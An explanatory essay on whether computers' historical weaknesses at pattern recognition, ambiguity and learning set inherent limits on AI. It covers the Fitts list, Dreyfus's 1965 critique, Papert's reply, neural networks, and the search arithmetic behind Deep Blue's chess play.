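# Do the limits of current computers show how far AI can progress?

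## The argument and its terms

One of the oldest arguments about how far artificial intelligence (AI) can progress starts from the uneven abilities of computers. Computers calculate and search through possibilities far better than people do, but for most of their history they have been poor at recognising patterns, coping with ambiguity and learning. Proponents of the argument conclude that computers will keep improving at what they do well, but that AI will still fall short of human intelligence, because intelligence depends on the abilities in which computers are weak. Critics reply that these weaknesses belong to the machines and methods of a particular period.

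The dispute matters to forecasters because the same failure can support different forecasts, depending on its cause. If a computer fails at a task because of what a computer is, more money, faster chips and better methods will not help, and forecasters can expect progress to level off. If it fails because of the equipment of the day, the failure may help predict when machines will manage the task, but it doesn't settle whether they will. The forum post *AI Performance on Human Tasks* based its predictions on a comparison of people and machines at poker, image classification, text summarisation, visual art and manual dexterity. It used the results to predict whether AI would replace people in each area or assist them.

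### The Fitts list

An early and influential version of the comparison comes from air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board funded a study of which jobs in a future control system should go to people and which to equipment. Ten psychologists wrote it, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) lists eleven statements about what people do better and what machines do better. Engineers now call these statements the Fitts list.

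According to six of the statements, people are better at detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from many cases to a general principle), and exercising judgement. According to the five others, "present-day machines" are better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (which includes computation), and doing many things at once. The list is a capability profile, meaning the pattern of tasks at which a kind of system is stronger or weaker than people.

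The reasons behind the entries are more revealing than the entries themselves. On perception, Fitts and colleagues pointed out that people can recognize their own car in different light, from different angles and under different amounts of dust. Engineers had not produced an instrument that versatile, and nobody had succeeded in building a machine capable of induction. These reasons describe what engineers had achieved by 1951. On flexibility, however, Fitts and colleagues wrote that a machine will try only the kinds of solution its designer planned for. That sounds like a claim about machines in general, and versions of it recur throughout the later debate.

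The ten psychologists warned alongside their list that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". But they did predict that people would have intensive duties in air traffic control for a good many years, and sixty years later de Winter and Dodou (2011) judged in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that this prediction had held up. It could hold up even if machines had no permanent limit, because cost, safety and slow engineering can also be reasons for people to keep doing a job.

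Later readers often took the list as something firmer. De Winter and Dodou cite critics who object to the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". Fitts himself came close to agreeing, and did not think the list marked a boundary. In 1962 he called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He also argued that if engineers cannot build a machine to match people at some function, this only shows that psychologists do not yet understand how people perform it.

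Has the profile changed? De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, put the eleven statements to 249 engineering master's students and to 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries, and asked each time whether people surpass machines or machines surpass people. Respondents placed machines ahead on detection, perception and long-term memory, which reverses three of the six entries on the human side. Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks, as de Winter and Hancock add, because the 1951 authors had anticipated it. (They had already remarked, for instance, that engineers can design machines to respond to wavelengths beyond the range of eyes and ears.)

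The survey records what people believed about machines, which is weaker evidence than a test of machines. People may have overestimated how well machines could perceive. In February 2016, Fortune (2016) reported on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with 14,000 participants. It found that people were still much better than machines at learning to recognise images, especially very small and blurry ones.

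### The argument in numbered form

A profile is only a description. To get from it to a forecast, the argument needs two more premises:

1. Computers are strong at search and calculation and weak at pattern recognition, ambiguity and learning.
2. The weakness comes from what computers are.
3. Human-level intelligence needs the weak abilities, and calculation cannot replace them.

Therefore AI will stop short of human-level intelligence.

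Premise 1 describes computers at a particular time, and AI researchers have made the same observation as readily as their critics. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a funding application to the US defence research agency, described programs for hard technical problems as almost routine by then, provided that someone could put the necessary knowledge into a restricted form. Its examples were DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules, and MATHLAB, which did algebra. The proposal acknowledged that things were "not nearly so clear" in learning, vision, planning and natural language. A version from 2002, the "Un-Fitts list" of Hoffman, Feltovich, Ford and Woods, identifies different weaknesses. According to Clark's summary of it in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, machines have little sensitivity to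 context, adapt poorly to change, and notice anomalies only within the categories their designers supplied.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. A person can accept premise 1 and reject premise 2, as Fitts in effect did in 1962. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case for premise 2 from 1965 onwards. Alan Turing had already objected in 1950 that people who call machines incapable of something are generalising from the machines they have seen, each designed for a very limited purpose. Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines and the reverse, also bears on premise 2. Such a regular pattern seems to need an explanation, though the explanation need not be that the pattern is permanent.

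Premise 3 makes two claims, and the argument depends on both. Even if computers were bad at recognising patterns and always would be, AI could still reach human level if another method produced the same results. A chess program that doesn't recognise patterns on the board the way a grandmaster does may still win by examining millions of positions. Someone who thinks this kind of substitution works in general can accept premises 1 and 2 and still deny the conclusion.

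The word "weak" is also ambiguous. In premise 1 it can mean "worse than people at present", but the conclusion follows only if it means "unable to reach the level that intelligence requires". Evidence of weakness in the first sense is much easier to find than evidence of weakness in the second.

### The terms

Search means finding a solution by generating possible steps and comparing where they lead. Someone planning a morning of errands is searching when they run through several orders in their head and pick the shortest.

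Brute force is search that relies on examining very many possibilities rather than on choosing well which to examine. For example, you can open a four-dial bicycle lock by trying every number from 0000 to 9999, which takes at most 10,000 tries. But a lock with *n* dials has 10ⁿ combinations, so eight dials give 100 million, which would take more than three years to try at one per second. This exponential growth in the number of possibilities is called the combinatorial explosion.

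A heuristic is a rule that shortens a search by guessing which possibilities deserve attention. With the bicycle lock, a thief might try the owner's birthday first. The guess may be wrong, but trying it takes only a few seconds and saves hours if it is right.

Pattern recognition means assigning varied, noisy or distorted inputs to the right category or meaning. The dusty car in the Fitts report is a fair everyday example.

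A phrase or situation is ambiguous when it could mean more than one thing and the right meaning depends on context. "Come early" means ten minutes before a dinner party and two hours before a flight. Most people act on it correctly without ever deciding how many minutes "early" is, and critics of AI have emphasized this skill most.

Learning is improvement from experience, without anyone rewriting the rules. For example, after a few days in a new flat, people reach for the right kitchen drawer. A thermostat that works better because its owner reprogrammed it has not learned.

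These abilities are less separate than premise 1 suggests. In *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) divided the problems of the field into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and explained how the first two depend on each other. Even when nobody knows how to solve a problem, a programmer can have the computer search through a large space of attempts, but this is usually "enormously inefficient". Pattern recognition makes the search more efficient by restricting each of the machine's methods to the problems that suit it. A machine that cannot tell which situations are alike must search more, and the combinatorial explosion determines how much more. This is probably the best reason to think that calculation cannot always replace recognition. It also means that better recognition would improve search.

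### Four meanings of "limit"

Someone who says "computers can't do that" may be describing a limit of one program, a method, the hardware and data of a period, or computation itself. The machines that read print around 1960 show how much these limits differ.

Mary Elizabeth Stevens surveyed character-reading machines in the National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Character Recognition* (May 1961). These machines moved the paper into position, scanned each printed symbol, compared the image with stored reference patterns, and output the code of the symbol they identified. IBM had just announced one, the 1418, for delivery in early 1962. It would read the typeface of the IBM 407, a business machine, at ten characters to the inch, or a related typeface at seven, but not an ordinary typed letter.

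By itself, that is a limit of one machine. Another company had already demonstrated a machine that could read typewritten pages if they were double-spaced and in upper-case elite type. Each machine failed on material the other could handle, so neither failure showed what print readers in general could do.

Both machines shared a restriction that came from their method. A reader that compares shapes with stored shapes needs a new stored set for each new typeface. Stevens quoted the remark that a Gothic A and an Arabic A are the same character but "entirely different patterns". Handwriting is harder still, since nobody writes a letter the same way twice. Manufacturers mostly dealt with this by controlling the input. They designed special typefaces, and, as Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* (2025) recounts, the drive to process more paper led to forms designed for the machines. The other solution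 is to change the method. The National Bureau of Standards survey gives the example of a machine that reads the letters *a, c, o, u, i* in a row. No acceptable English word contains that sequence, so the machine should replace the *o* with a *q*. A program that uses context this way to resolve an ambiguity can run on the same computer as before.

Even a better method may need computers or data that researchers don't yet have. In an MIT progress report of the 1960s, Minsky wrote that only two things held AI back: the amount of qualified effort and "machine limitations that still prohibit more ambitious experiments". The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Oct. 11, 1967*, a short history of an early reading machine, credits the later success of computer vision to more powerful computers combined with massive collections of images. The engineers of 1961 had neither, and they spent much of their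 effort on positioning the paper.

To establish a limit of computation itself for reading, somebody would have to show that no program, on any computer and with any amount of data, could sort varied letter shapes correctly. A weaker limit would be that such a program exists, but every version would need more steps than anyone could ever run. Mathematicians have proved results of both kinds for certain problems. Nobody could have derived one from the IBM 1418, and the readers that followed it soon handled more. Munson (1968) called the recognition of machine printing a commercial reality, with a trend towards "broader and less controlled classes of input". IBM's booklet for the 1964 World's Fair, quoted by Fund in *This Date in History*, had promised machines that would eventually interpret handwriting directly, and in October 1967 the trade paper *Computerworld* ran the headline "Large claims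 made for handprinting reader". Hackaday now treats flawless reading by a phone camera as the ordinary expectation, which shows how far the standard has moved, although it doesn't measure accuracy.

An inherent limit follows from what computers are, and no better hardware, method or data could remove it. A temporary limit follows from the hardware, methods or data of a given time. The failure of a single program is also temporary, since programmers can write another. Premise 2 is the claim that an inherent limit exists, but nearly all the evidence people offer for it is that particular programs failed in particular years.

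When a computer misreads the letters on a page, the error looks the same whether the limit behind it is temporary or inherent. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing one thing at a time, first the program, then the method, then the hardware and the data, to see whether the error goes away. If it does, the limit was temporary, but if it remains, the limit may be inherent or nobody may have tried the right method yet.

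## Dreyfus's case that the limits are inherent

Premise 2, the claim that computers are weak at some tasks because of what computers are, needs more support than a list of failures. Dreyfus (1965) tried to provide that support in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The paper grew out of an informal talk that Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, gave in August 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. His claim covered only digital computers, which work in separate steps on exactly specified symbols. He accepted that the brain is a physical device that processes information, and he thought people might eventually build other devices that work like it.

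Dreyfus began with the record in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three he found early success followed by disappointment, while pattern recognition had no easy early successes. In 1957 a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work of mathematical logic. Five years later one of its creators, Allen Newell, admitted that most of the basic problems of organising such programs were still unsolved to some extent. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation in ten years, and had mainly learned how complicated language is. In October 1960 a chess program by Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

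Dreyfus suspected that progress had slowed because the research had been heading in the wrong direction from the start, rather than because the work was getting gradually harder. He compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He also compared them to the alchemists of his title, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Both comparisons only work if the early results could not lead to the goal. He argued for this by looking at how people perform the same tasks.

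### Three abilities that people use

Dreyfus's main example is a chess player thinking aloud. The player remarks that an opposing rook is undefended. He then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and capture the rook. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out". It is search, which programs also do. But the player had to notice the rook before he could count anything out, and Dreyfus called this noticing "zeroing in".

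Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a chess player considers fewer than 100 positions when analysing a move. Dreyfus thought this was far too few for the player to have checked every piece and its possible defenders and then followed up what he found. He proposed that cues from all over the board make some areas look promising or dangerous, although the player never attends to the cues. He called this fringe consciousness, after William James's phrase for things at the edge of awareness, such as a ticking clock that people notice only when it stops.

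One objection is that the player may count out the possibilities unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that if unconscious counting works well, it should continue until the best move comes to mind, and if it works badly, the player gains nothing by switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a quick, rough filter followed by a slow, careful check is a sensible division of labour, even if both consist of discrete steps.

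Dreyfus used problem solving to illustrate the ability to tell the essential from the inessential. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver compared its current position with its goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. For a version that planned its solutions to logic problems, the designers sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential ones, which changed an expression a lot (for example, reducing "P or P" to "P"), and four inessential ones, which changed it only slightly ("P or Q" to "Q or P"). The program first solved a simplified problem in which the inessential changes made no difference, then used that solution as a plan for the full problem. Dreyfus pointed out that the designers had done the sorting themselves before they wrote the program, and in his view the sorting was the part that took insight.

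Dreyfus calls people's ability to act on "come early" without fixing its exact meaning ambiguity tolerance. His own example is "stand near me", which means pressing up against the speaker when said to a child in a crowd, but could mean standing a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where physicists developed the atomic bomb.

Dreyfus argued that pattern recognition needs all these abilities together. People can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to a typical Cézanne, even if the two share no exact trait. For any list of traits a programmer writes, someone can invent a new example that resembles the others but has none of the listed traits. Dreyfus therefore expected the other fields to progress only after a breakthrough in pattern recognition.

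### What Dreyfus conceded

So far this shows only that people and programs work differently. A program might still get the same results in a different way. Dreyfus made two concessions on this point that later summaries of his position tend to omit.

Dreyfus granted that the brain obeys physics and chemistry, and that a digital computer could in principle solve the equations for any physical process. Given enough memory and time, it could therefore simulate a brain. In practice he thought this hopeless, because nobody knew the equations and even the simplest reaction would take too long to calculate. He also argued that such a simulation wouldn't show that people think in discrete steps, since a solution of ions settles into equilibrium without going through the steps a computer uses to calculate the result.

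Dreyfus also conceded that he saw "no way to fix a limit" to how closely clever heuristics might approximate human results. He thought only experiment could show how far faster machines and better programs would get, although the recent slowdown suggested to him that "the boundary may be near".

These concessions leave little room for an inherent limit on what computers can do with the information they have, so Dreyfus looked for a limit on what information they can receive. He argued that a digital computer accepts only separate, unambiguous items, and so can never receive some of the information people use in everyday life.

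### Three arguments of principle

The argument from an endless list of facts uses a bet on a horse race. People usually go by the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, and Dreyfus allowed that a machine restricted to these facts might do better than an average handicapper. But the result may depend on something else. The horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner. The argument then runs as follows:

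1. No one can write down in advance every fact that might matter.
2. If the machine examines each possible factor to see whether it matters, it never finishes.
3. If it leaves some out in order to finish, it will sometimes miss a fact that an intelligent person would have used.
4. Choosing the extra factors at random does not help, because the machine needs a list to choose from. Chess supplies one, since a finite set of concepts fixes everything that can happen on the board. Daily life does not.

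Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because such facts stay on the fringe of consciousness until they become relevant. The weakest part of his argument is the assumption in step 2 that a machine can take account of a fact only by examining it separately.

The same difficulty leads to a regress of planning programs. The relevant facts in a real problem aren't marked, so a program needs a plan that specifies which facts and operations are essential. If the programmer doesn't supply the plan, another program has to make it. But that program must also tell the essential from the inessential, so it needs a planning program of its own, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people avoid the regress because they have needs, which are often vague at first but still guide their search. For example, someone who feels restless one evening may not realize they wanted company until a friend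 rings and the restlessness goes away.

A machine might instead stop the regress by learning from experience which operations are essential, without needing a programmer or a higher planner. Dreyfus considered and rejected this, because he thought a learner must be able to tell what is essential before it can learn anything from experience. His objection would not be decisive if a learner could begin with crude distinctions and improve them by trial, instead of needing the whole ability at the start.

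The circle of context arises because a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists largely of other words whose meanings depend in turn on that word. According to Dreyfus, a computer must settle each meaning before it can use it. To settle one word it must first settle all the others, so it can never begin. People leave all the meanings slightly open and make them only as definite as the activity requires.

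He found the same circle in chess. A program that scores positions needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether its capture would reveal a check, who is attacking and who is ahead. But to define those factors exactly, the programmer must say which pieces are in danger. The program must therefore either rely on a circular definition or leave out some factors and play crudely.

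Dreyfus was not consistent about chess. When discussing the endless list, he called the obstacle "only a practical objection", because a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. A few pages later he wrote that the limits of a heuristic chess program would become "a matter of principle". The two statements are compatible if the limit in principle applies only to programs that can't calculate everything and so rely on an evaluation function. But Dreyfus also admitted that it was unclear how complete a definition of danger would have to be for good or even mediocre play. A crude evaluation function combined with enough search might be enough, and his argument doesn't show how to tell in advance.

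### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus turned these arguments into forecasts by dividing intelligent activity into four areas. The table shortens his examples.

| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic: meaning and context are irrelevant | Naming a country that starts with the last letter of the previous one; word-by-word translation; trial and error in a maze | Programmable |
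| II. Non-formal: meaning and context matter and nobody has spelled them out | Riddles; translating natural language; loosely defined problems; recognising varied and distorted patterns | Intractable |
| III. Simple formal: exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Nim; noughts and crosses; checkers; reading a typed page | Programmable, with more progress to come |
| IV. Complex formal: exact rules, but too many possibilities to calculate | Chess; Go; complex combinatory problems; recognising complex patterns in noise | Programmable only to a small extent |

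A single field of research can fall into more than one area of the table. Translation belongs in Area I when a machine replaces words using a dictionary, and in Area II when it has to understand the text. Dreyfus argued that early success gave way to failure because researchers had started with the parts of each field that belong in Areas I and III, and had then assumed that the remaining parts posed the same kind of problem.

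Dreyfus recommended that people and machines work together in Areas II and IV. He thought that a chess player who zeroed in and let a computer do the counting out would be a formidable opponent. Real progress in Area II, he argued, would require machines that "could not be digital computers".

The paper's forecasts are its most testable part, and the two pessimistic ones have held up poorly. Programs using deep search and learned evaluation functions now outplay the best humans at chess and Go. Natural language was Dreyfus's clearest example of an intractable activity, but language models running on digital hardware now translate it and use context to work out what most sentences mean.

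### Papert's reply and the MacHack game

The most detailed early answer came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician who ran an AI laboratory at MIT with Marvin Minsky. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, wrote with open contempt (his subtitle is "A Budget of Fallacies"), but he also separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that digital computers have a limit somewhere, that AI research has stagnated, and that the limit lies just beyond what programs can already do. Researchers would learn nothing useful from a proof that a limit exists unless it showed where the limit was.

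Papert objected to the argument from the endless list of facts, saying that a person at the races also misses things. A machine that leaves out a possibly relevant fact will sometimes do worse than some intelligent human, but so will any other human. Papert called the argument's mistake the "superhuman human fallacy". The argument rules out machine intelligence only if intelligence means never overlooking what matters, and people don't meet that standard either. It doesn't show that machines can't have ordinary human ability.

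This answers the claim that the machine must fail, but it doesn't explain how people so often bring the right fact to mind. No program of the time did anything comparable across everyday life. Papert thought this was because the programs lacked knowledge. He asked whether a program plays chess badly because it is a computer or because it is an "ignorant computer", and noted that Dreyfus had no way to tell.

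For the circle of context he used school algebra:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Adding the two equations gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. By Dreyfus's reasoning the equations should have no solution, because neither *x* nor *y* can be worked out without knowing something about the other. A program can handle *x* as an exact symbol before its value is settled. Papert believed that Dreyfus had confused the symbol with its value, and had concluded that because a computer's symbols are exact, whatever they stand for must be settled too.

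Programs of the 1960s already did this with pictures. Adolfo Guzman's program divided a drawing of piled-up blocks into separate objects, using places where one edge runs into another to form a T. A single junction of this kind doesn't show which region is in front, but the program combined many of them into one interpretation of the scene. Such examples show that mutual dependence is not a barrier in itself. The dependence between words in a language may still be harder to manage than the dependence between two equations, and Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that dealt with speech, vision or text.

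Papert's criticism of Dreyfus's numbers was stronger. Dreyfus had put checkers in Area III partly because, he said, a program could explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". Papert calculated that even with only five legal moves per turn, there are 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion, and a computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a move. Checkers programs therefore could not have been exploring every possibility to that depth.

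Checkers and chess differ in degree. Papert accepted averages of about 7 legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess. At those averages, looking six moves ahead means considering about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. A computer a few thousand times faster would make up that difference. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the machines of their first decade without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity could do.

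Papert distinguished four barriers to building an intelligent robot: Turing Barriers (things no finite machine can do), Theory Barriers (things nobody yet knows how to do), Economic Barriers (too little money) and People Barriers (too few talented researchers). Only a Turing Barrier is an inherent limit. He held that intelligence depends on a large body of knowledge, so he expected money and people to be the main obstacles. The experiments Dreyfus cited had taken less programming effort than developing a new programming language, so their failure is weak evidence for a Turing Barrier.

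The best-remembered episode is a chess game that Dreyfus lost in 1967. Papert had arranged for him to play MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. The newsletter SIGART printed the game with the phrase "no chess program can play even amateur chess" from Dreyfus's paper. Dreyfus complained that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had made no prediction. The paper supports him, since the sentence comes from its survey of existing programs. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

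The game refutes the claim that chess programs had stopped improving. It also weakens the inference that slow progress means a limit is near, because Dreyfus had drawn that inference about chess only two years earlier. And it counts against the idea that machines cannot zero in. Before searching, programs of this kind used a plausible-move generator to pick out the legal moves worth following up. Papert compared the generator to zeroing in, but warned against taking the comparison too literally.

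But it was one game against one amateur. It had no bearing on language or anything else in Area II, and it did not show that people play chess the way MacHack did. It did not even contradict the forecast for Area IV, which allowed for a small amount of success. Papert himself claimed only that the program played creditable tournament chess and was no world champion.

Papert used the game to pose a dilemma. If Dreyfus dismissed MacHack as insignificant, his boundary would lie above the level of most human players, and he could no longer call researchers deluded for hoping to reach ordinary human competence. If he accepted it as significant, his way of locating the boundary had already failed once, and nobody had reason to trust it for translation or vision. A boundary could still exist under the first option, but one that high would be of little use to forecasters.

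### Neural networks and the "different type of computer"

Dreyfus found one ally among the leading figures in computing, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In a discussion published in 1962, Shannon had suggested that efficient machines for pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". He imagined a computer whose single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions, and which naturally works with patterns, concepts and vague similarities. Shannon called this a feeling, but Dreyfus, who quoted him at length, read it as support for the much stronger claim that a digital machine, by its nature, cannot cope with ambiguity.

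In the late 1980s, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, wrote about neural networks in the journal *Daedalus*. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* described two rival research programmes that had begun in the 1950s. Newell and Simon treated the computer as a device for manipulating symbols by formal rules. Frank Rosenblatt wanted to model how a network of neurons learns to tell patterns apart. He trained a device called a perceptron on examples, and planned either to build such networks physically or to simulate them on a digital computer.

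Both programmes did well on easy problems and ran into the combinatorial explosion on harder ones. But by 1970, the symbolic programme had nearly all the money, and network research had almost none. Dreyfus and Dreyfus put much of the blame on a book by Minsky and Papert. The book proved that single-layer perceptrons need absurdly large resources for certain tasks, such as telling whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. The proofs did not cover networks with more layers, and Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would be sterile, but many readers considered the question settled. Papert had criticised Dreyfus for assuming that all later programs would share the weakness of early ones, and his own guess about layered networks was a similar mistake.

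By 1992 Dreyfus had changed the target of his critique. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) described his work since 1965 as a repeated attempt to justify one intuition, that AI built from facts and rules would eventually fail. He thought this approach had now failed, but added that nobody had proved it impossible. He also kept a version of the endless list argument, that a program that stores facts usually takes longer to find the relevant one as it learns more, whereas people who know more about a situation find other relevant knowledge more easily.

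To Dreyfus, neural networks seemed to escape this objection. Their designers supply examples of inputs and correct outputs, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network produces suitable outputs. The network doesn't need a list of facts to search or a rule for each case. Dreyfus concluded that computers running such networks "do not count as physical symbol systems", Newell and Simon's name for devices that produce intelligence by manipulating symbols. He left open whether networks could be intelligent, and warned that their successes might not generalise any better than those of the 1960s.

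A neural network fits Shannon's description of a different type of computer fairly well, but the digital chips it runs on do not. The network's knowledge lies in the whole pattern of connection strengths, so a single connection need not have a job that anyone can easily describe. The network also responds to similarities it has learned from examples. The chips, however, add and multiply numbers in discrete steps, as computers did in 1965. Shannon's remark is loose enough to cover a new way of organising computation on familiar hardware. Dreyfus's 1965 position does not allow for this, because he said the machines could not be digital computers and looked forward in the long run to "non-digital automata".

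Dreyfus's forecast was about what digital computers could be made to do, so his remarks about simulation do not save it. He had argued that a computer calculating the behaviour of an ion solution doesn't process information in the way the solution does. A defender could similarly say that the chip only does arithmetic, while the recognition belongs to the neural network it simulates. This may be a good description of how such systems work, but they still run on digital computers. In 1965 he considered only two routes to human-level results on a digital computer: writing rules, or simulating the chemistry of the brain, which he rightly thought impractical. Neural networks take a middle route, borrowing the idea of learning by changing connections but leaving out the chemistry. Rosenblatt had been working on this since the 1950s, but nothing by him appears in the 1965 paper's bibliography.

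There is a good case that Dreyfus was vindicated. He said that hand-written rules and lists of facts would not capture language and perception, at a time when the leading researchers were building their programs that way. He identified relevance and context as the central difficulties. He also said that progress in other areas depended on pattern recognition, and that people recognise things without explicit lists of traits. The systems that eventually succeeded at translation and image recognition learn from examples, much as his diagnosis would suggest.

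The case that Dreyfus was refuted rests on his claim about machines. In the opening summary of his 1965 paper, he wrote that significant developments in Areas II and IV "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Those developments came on digital computers, after researchers changed the method and used far more computing power and data. By the test of changing one thing at a time, the limits he had identified in translation and pattern recognition were temporary.

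The refutation matters more for forecasting, because premise 2 is about computers and Dreyfus's best insights were about one method. Someone could still defend premise 2 today by arguing that neural networks lack something human intelligence needs. But the three arguments of 1965 don't establish that, because they apply to programs that must list the relevant facts, get the essential distinctions from a programmer and fix every meaning in advance.

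## Search and brute-force calculation

Dreyfus put chess and Go in the same area of his table, but programmers needed different methods to beat the best human players at each. In chess, an enormous search combined with knowledge that people had written down was enough to beat the world champion. Go programs reached professional strength only after they had learned from examples how to judge positions. Comparing the two games is the best available way to find out how far calculation can replace judgement.

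### How far ahead a computer can look

A game program searches a tree of possible moves and replies, each leading to a new position. If a player has *b* legal moves on average and the program looks *d* moves ahead (counting each side's move as one), the tree ends in about *b*ᵈ positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives a *b* of about 35 and a game length of about 80 moves for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. A complete chess tree would therefore contain about 35⁸⁰, or 3 × 10¹²³, sequences of moves.

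No computer can search that far, so the program has to stop early and score the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, a procedure that does no further searching. The simplest one for chess adds up the pieces, with a queen worth nine pawns and a rook worth five. The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming that each player will choose their best move.

Alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip parts of the tree that can't change its choice. Suppose it has found one move that keeps the game level. It then considers a second move, and the first reply it examines lets the opponent win the program's queen. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can reject it without examining the other replies.

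Without pruning, a program searching two moves deep scores 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions. With ideal pruning, it examines all 35 replies to its best move but only one reply to each of the other 34 moves, which makes 69 positions. In a deeper tree the reduction recurs at every second level, so the total falls from about *b*ᵈ to about *b*^(*d*/2), and the program can look twice as far ahead for the same work.

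Alpha-beta pruning achieves the ideal figure only if it examines the best moves first, so the program has to estimate which moves are good before searching them. Simple rules, such as trying captures before quiet moves, do this well. According to *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, real chess programs order their moves almost perfectly. A bad estimate slows the search but doesn't change the answer, because alpha-beta pruning always finds a move as good as the one a full search would choose.

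A computer that examines 200 million positions a second can examine 3.6 × 10¹⁰ positions if it has three minutes for a move. Without pruning, it can search chess to a depth *d* where 35ᵈ = 3.6 × 10¹⁰, so *d* = log(3.6 × 10¹⁰) ÷ log 35, or about 6.8.

| | Chess (*b* = 35) | Go (*b* = 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves ahead without pruning | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Moves ahead with ideal pruning | 13.7 | 8.8 |
| Extra moves from a computer 1,000 times faster, with ideal pruning | 3.9 | 2.5 |

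The last row shows how the combinatorial explosion limits the benefit of faster hardware. A thousandfold increase in speed lets a chess program search about four moves further, and a Go program two or three. Whether that is enough depends on how accurately the evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops.

### Deep Blue and the label "brute force"

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½. According to its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, the machine had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess. Each chip could search at least 2 million positions a second. The usual figure for the whole machine is 200 million positions a second, which Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, compared with two a second for Kasparov. The designers reported an average of 126 million for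 the longer searches in the match. In three minutes Deep Blue looked about 12 moves ahead along every line, and it would have looked about two moves further if it hadn't spent part of its time following selected lines much deeper. That is close to the depth in the table for ideal pruning.

Such figures explain why many people called the victory brute force. In *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004) argued that progress in computer chess had come most directly from faster hardware, not mainly from anything that might be called artificial intelligence. Schaeffer also gave hardware much of the credit for the success of game programs, along with new algorithms and a better understanding of the problems.

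Deep Blue contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. Its evaluation function used over 8,000 features, including the safety of the king, trapped pieces, passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), and a rook on the seventh rank. People chose all of these features and tuned how much each counted. In their slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, the designers said they aimed to build in every evaluation term found in chess books, and that "chip speed is secondary". Hsu (1999) repeated in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that speed was secondary, though still important.

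The designers had already accepted a slower machine in exchange for more chess knowledge. The chips in an earlier version, Deep Thought 2, could not recognise "bishops of opposite color", a situation in which each player has one bishop and the two move on different-coloured squares. This makes a draw much more likely. The team added this knowledge in software, even though doing so slowed the search and caused errors where the software and the chips interacted.

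Deep Blue first played a match against Kasparov in February 1996, searching 50 to 100 million positions a second, and lost by 4 points to 2. Before the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips. But they had concluded that the search was already good enough, and Campbell and colleagues reported spending "the vast majority" of their time on the evaluation function. They expanded it from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, partly to correct weaknesses exposed in the games against Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. By the arithmetic above, doubling the speed lets a chess program look less than half a move further ahead. This suggests that the added knowledge mattered more than the added chips, but the team changed both at once, and the six-game rematch was too short to separate the two effects.

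The search was also selective. An earlier machine had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who calculated much deeper than it did. The team concluded that strong players can always see further along the lines that matter than a machine that searches every line equally, so they made Deep Blue extend its search wherever one player's threats left the other with very few good replies. It still examined every line to a minimum depth, which the designers called "insurance" against simple errors.

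The insurance part of Deep Blue's search was brute force, but the extensions and the evaluation function were not. So the match shows that calculation can beat a world champion when people have already put their own judgement into a form that a chip can use, but not that calculation alone can.

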